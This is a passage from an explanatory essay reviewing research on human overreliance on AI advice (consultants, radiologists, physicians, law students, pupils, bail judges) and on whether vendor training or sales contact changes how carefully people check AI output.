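The apparent effect of training also depends on what a study measures. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, an analyst who accepts everything will be right equally often but catch no errors. If a course made the analyst suspicious of everything, the analyst would catch the errors but also reject good advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore treats appropriate reliance as two abilities, following good advice and rejecting bad advice, and notes that researchers often measure them separately.

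### The consultants who did worse with an overview

In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an early experiment on training with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They chose a business problem that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, tended to get wrong. The consultants read interview comments and financial data, then wrote a memo with a recommendation. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus an overview of how to prompt it.

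About 84 per cent of the consultants who worked without AI got the right answer. According to MIT Sloan, accuracy was 13 percentage points lower among those given GPT-4 and 24 points lower among those given both GPT-4 and the overview, or roughly 70 and 60 per cent. The difference between the two AI groups may be partly chance, but the overview clearly didn't prevent the drop in accuracy. Dell'Acqua's explanation was that people "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

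GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve that problem. The overview was about prompting rather than checking, so we can't infer much from the result about courses that teach people to doubt an answer.

### Automation bias among doctors

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily, is much older than language models. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review's clearest experimental evidence comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

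| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Those ten correct suggestions at the start resemble a sales demonstration, in which the tool always works. But the study didn't test whether the correct suggestions caused the later mistakes, and we may not learn much about real products from a simulated one that errs this often.

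Training in AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent, while those who got the unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

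The trial varied the errors, but every doctor in it had taken the 20-hour course, so the results don't show whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse.

The way a product presents its advice may matter as much as any training course. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions unaided and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. But when a doctor had been right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer 92 per cent of the time if the advice came without a citation and 35 per cent if it came with one.

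Doctors' acceptance of correct advice that they needed also rose, from 34 to 77 per cent, when the advice carried a citation. So they seem to have treated a citation as a sign of quality whether or not the advice was correct. The advice that happened to carry a citation may have differed in other ways from the advice that didn't. Still, a vendor that adds citations to reassure customers should probably also teach them to open the source.

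### Training that gets people to use the tool

Much vendor training aims to get people to use a tool regularly, and some evidence suggests this can be good for them. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) randomly assigned 164 law students to take an exam without AI, with optional access to a language model, or with the same access plus about ten minutes of training. The exam asked them to spot the legal issues in a set of facts.

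Training raised the share of students who used the model from 26 to 41 per cent. Trained students scored 0.27 grade points, about a third of a letter grade, higher than untrained students with access. Students who had access but no training did no better than students without AI, and they wrote shorter answers.

Chen and Bao then tried to determine whether training had helped by making existing users better at working with the model or by persuading more students to use it. Their estimates favour the second explanation, with wide margins of error. This gives some support to launch emails and champions, since some people who would benefit from a tool never try it. But the study covered only one exam, and the grades don't show how well students caught the model's mistakes, which matters because a tool that helps on the average exam question can still mislead a lawyer about an important case.

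A much larger trial has been under way at a large European bank. Alfaro (2026), in *Moving Laggards*, registered a plan to randomly divide about 10,000 employees into four equal groups. One gets short AI training sessions, one gets emails that encourage use and share examples, one gets both and one gets neither. The investigators include staff of OpenAI and of the Spanish bank BBVA, which is presumably the bank in the trial. BBVA is extending ChatGPT Enterprise to all 120,000 employees, and OpenAI plans to develop training programmes with it.

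The main outcome is the number of messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools. The investigators will also measure OpenAI's share of employees' messages across rival AI products and check whether use persists in weeks five to eight, a longer follow-up than in most of these experiments. The trial was due to finish on 31 October 2026 and has no published results yet.

This design is a good test of whether training makes people use ChatGPT more, but it can't show whether they use it better. Although the registration mentions "quality" as an aim, its listed outcomes are the amount, range and persistence of use, along with employees' own opinions. They don't include the share of errors that employees caught, and neither do the targets in Anthropic's playbook for business customers.

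### Training that teaches people to question the answer

The best recent evidence that a short course can change how people check a model's answers comes from a French middle school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), pupils aged 13 to 15 took a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the pupils weren't told that half of the prompts lacked important information.

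Pupils who had attended accepted the bad prompts 51.5 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent in the control group. When they used a bad prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for the control group. They accepted good prompts about as often as the control group did, so they had apparently not become suspicious of everything. However, the statistical test for that difference was inconclusive. Their final answers were modestly better.

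The evidence has weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than individual pupils at random, and they had to exclude 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Two days is also short compared with the years for which a police officer or claims handler has to keep checking, with a queue of work and no researcher present.

Self-reported skill is a poor substitute for observing how people use AI. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) likewise reports no correlation between students' self-rated AI literacy and how they relied on AI advice. One explanation it offers is that students may feel knowledgeable without being able to recognise an unreliable answer.

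In the experiment reported in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model going through training. Their self-reported AI literacy averaged 55.2 points, against 51.4 in the control group. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, possibly because both had learned about the limits of AI. The role play may have taught people something useful, but higher self-ratings don't establish that they would catch more errors. A badge or satisfaction survey at the end of a vendor's course has the same limitation unless someone also tests how well participants catch errors.

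### Teaching users where a model fails

General warnings leave users to work out which answers to doubt. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tried to give them specific rules. Their method works in four steps:

1. Record how people decide without the AI, and when they choose to rely on it.
2. Find groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little.
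3. Have a language model describe each group in plain words, and refine the description with counterexamples.
4. Teach people the resulting rules before they start work.

For instance, a rule might be to ignore the AI on blurred pictures taken at night. In an earlier version, the researchers asked people to describe the groups themselves, and only half described them accurately. The people who gave accurate descriptions performed better, so the team automated the descriptions.

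This onboarding made people working with the AI 5.2 per cent more accurate at spotting traffic lights in poor-quality road images. It had no effect when people answered multiple-choice exam questions with a language model. Showing people recommendations about when to use the AI, without the onboarding, made them less accurate on those questions.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the method had failed with language models. They began with whether there was anything worth teaching, and judged each type of question by two numbers:

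- Coverage is the number of errors of that type divided by all of the model's errors.
- The error ratio is the number of wrong answers of that type divided by the number of right ones.

Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in total. On questions about loan interest, it gives 20 wrong answers and 40 right ones. Coverage, the share of all its mistakes that fall in this topic, is 20 per cent, and the error ratio, wrong answers divided by right ones, is 0.5. The model gets one in three of these questions wrong, so it is useful for a user to remember to be careful with them.

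In a set of 4,900 school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had an error ratio of at least 0.5 on five problem types, which made up 37.6 per cent of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one such type, which made up 11.2 per cent of its errors. Someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning about the other 89 per cent. If this holds for later models, lessons about specific weaknesses will become less useful as models improve. They also go out of date whenever the vendor changes the model, which now happens several times a year.

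Stringham and colleagues also found that Mozannar's automatic method did not accurately recover the model's known weak spots, so it had probably been teaching people poor rules. In their own user study, people who learned real failure patterns became better at predicting when the model would go wrong, but their final answers were no more accurate. Someone who knows that the model is bad at algebra may still not be good enough at algebra to correct it. This kind of training therefore needs a workplace where people who distrust an answer can ask a colleague.

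People also learn about errors by running into them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI that failed 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the time. Those who saw more errors used it less. Failures on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than failures on hard ones. A vendor that shows new customers a realistic share of failures would therefore probably make them more cautious, but also lower its usage figures somewhat. The experiment didn't test whether seeing errors helps people know which answers to doubt.

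### Judges who went back to their old habits

Laboratory studies mostly show people trusting machines too much, but American judges have often ignored risk assessment tools. In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in bail decisions, with release without money bail as the default for people rated low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the effects in more than one million criminal cases.

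According to The Intercept (2020), the share of defendants released without paying bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson told the site that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

The effect on who got out of jail was smaller from the start, presumably because many of those released without bail would otherwise have paid it. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that pretrial release among low- and moderate-risk defendants rose 4 percentage points, from 63 to 67 per cent. It would have risen 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but the median judge overruled it about two thirds of the time.

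Judges may have had good reasons for some of their drift away from the tool. According to the abstract of Stevenson's study, in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases. A judge who noticed these increases might sensibly have become more cautious about releasing people. Drift away from a tool is evidence that its influence faded, but not that its users were wrong.

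*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) draws on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a risk score meant to help with sentencing. Judges overwhelmingly ignored the score, apparently from the start, and some interviewees called it "worthless" or "boring".

Neither study varied training or contact with a vendor, so they are better evidence that workplace habits matter than that trainers don't. Kentucky does show that a short trial can mislead, since a study that stopped after six months would have recorded a 13-point success. It also shows that a default influences people less when they have to make a decision each time. A bail judge has to decide every case, and overruling the default takes little extra effort, whereas Mountain View's police left Flock's statewide lookup on for 17 months because nobody had to think about it.

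### Sales visits to doctors

Data on sales contact is far better for prescription drugs than for AI. Drug companies send representatives to doctors' offices to promote particular products, which is called detailing. Between 2006 and 2012, some American teaching hospitals restricted these visits. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) used the restrictions as a natural experiment.

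Researchers compared 2,126 doctors at 19 teaching hospitals in five states with 24,593 similar doctors whose hospitals had not changed their rules, according to ENTtoday. They tracked the market share of promoted drugs in each group before and after the restrictions. The comparison group helps separate the effect of the restrictions from other causes of lost sales, such as a cheap new rival, that would affect both groups.

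Promoted drugs had an average market share of 19.3 per cent before the restrictions. Their share then fell by 1.67 percentage points more than among comparison doctors, a relative drop of nearly 9 per cent. Unpromoted drugs gained 0.84 points. These changes are modest for an individual doctor but add up to large sums across a national drug market.

Strict rules seem to have worked better than loose ones. Eleven of the hospitals limited gifts, restricted representatives' access and set out how they would enforce the rules. Eight of those saw significant changes in prescribing, according to Psychiatric News (2017), compared with one of the eight hospitals with looser policies. The equivalent for a police department or a bank would be a rule on who may talk to salespeople, with someone to enforce it.

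*Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, a review of the research, calls this a "direct causal link", which is a little too strong. The hospitals that restricted visits chose to do so, and they may have been discouraging expensive drugs in other ways at the same time. The stricter policies also combined several restrictions, so the study can't separate the effect of losing the conversations from the effect of losing the free lunches.

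The comparison with AI tools is even looser. Doctors choose between rival drugs for every patient, so a salesperson can win or lose a prescription at each visit. But a police officer usually has only one face-search tool, and the vendor's staff influence how often and how carefully the officer uses it, which market share doesn't measure. An AI vendor can also change settings, monitor use and write the help pages after the sale, while a drug representative can't change the pill.

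Sales contact might influence AI users more than it influences doctors. Doctors spend years learning medicine from people who don't sell drugs, while an officer may have learned everything about a face-search tool from the company that makes it. But an office worker whose employer has already bought the software may never meet a salesperson. The drug study doesn't show which of these differences matters more.

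Colette DeJong and R. Adams Dudley warned in an editorial on the study that restricting visits without a replacement could deprive doctors of useful education about new drugs. Medicine already has a replacement called "academic detailing", in which educators visit doctors one to one, as salespeople do, but teach from non-commercial evidence. *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, a systematic review, describes this as an effective way to encourage evidence-based prescribing since the 1980s. So personal contact can serve the customer's interests when someone other than the seller pays for it. A police association or a banking regulator could send its own trainers too.

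### What nobody has tested

The AI experiments measured use, checking and accuracy, but none measured whether training makes people obey an acceptable-use policy. A course on spotting false matches may teach an officer not to rely too much on the software, but it wouldn't stop him from looking up a former girlfriend. It is an open question whether an hour of training on the rules would stop him, or whether it would work only if officers also knew that someone read the logs.

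No published trial seems to have compared a vendor's standard onboarding with a more cautious version, or randomly varied how often customer-success staff contact a client. The effects of usage leaderboards, of support staff who suggest rephrasing a blocked request, and of sales examples that break the vendor's own policy also seem to be unmeasured, as do the effects of the checks and onboarding in access programmes for hacking models.

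Vendors could fill some of these gaps at little cost, because they already run the courses and hold the usage data. In a trial the size of the one with the 10,000 bank employees, a vendor could give half of the trained group an extra session on checking. Independent reviewers could then score a random sample of finished work from each group, once in the first month and again a year later.
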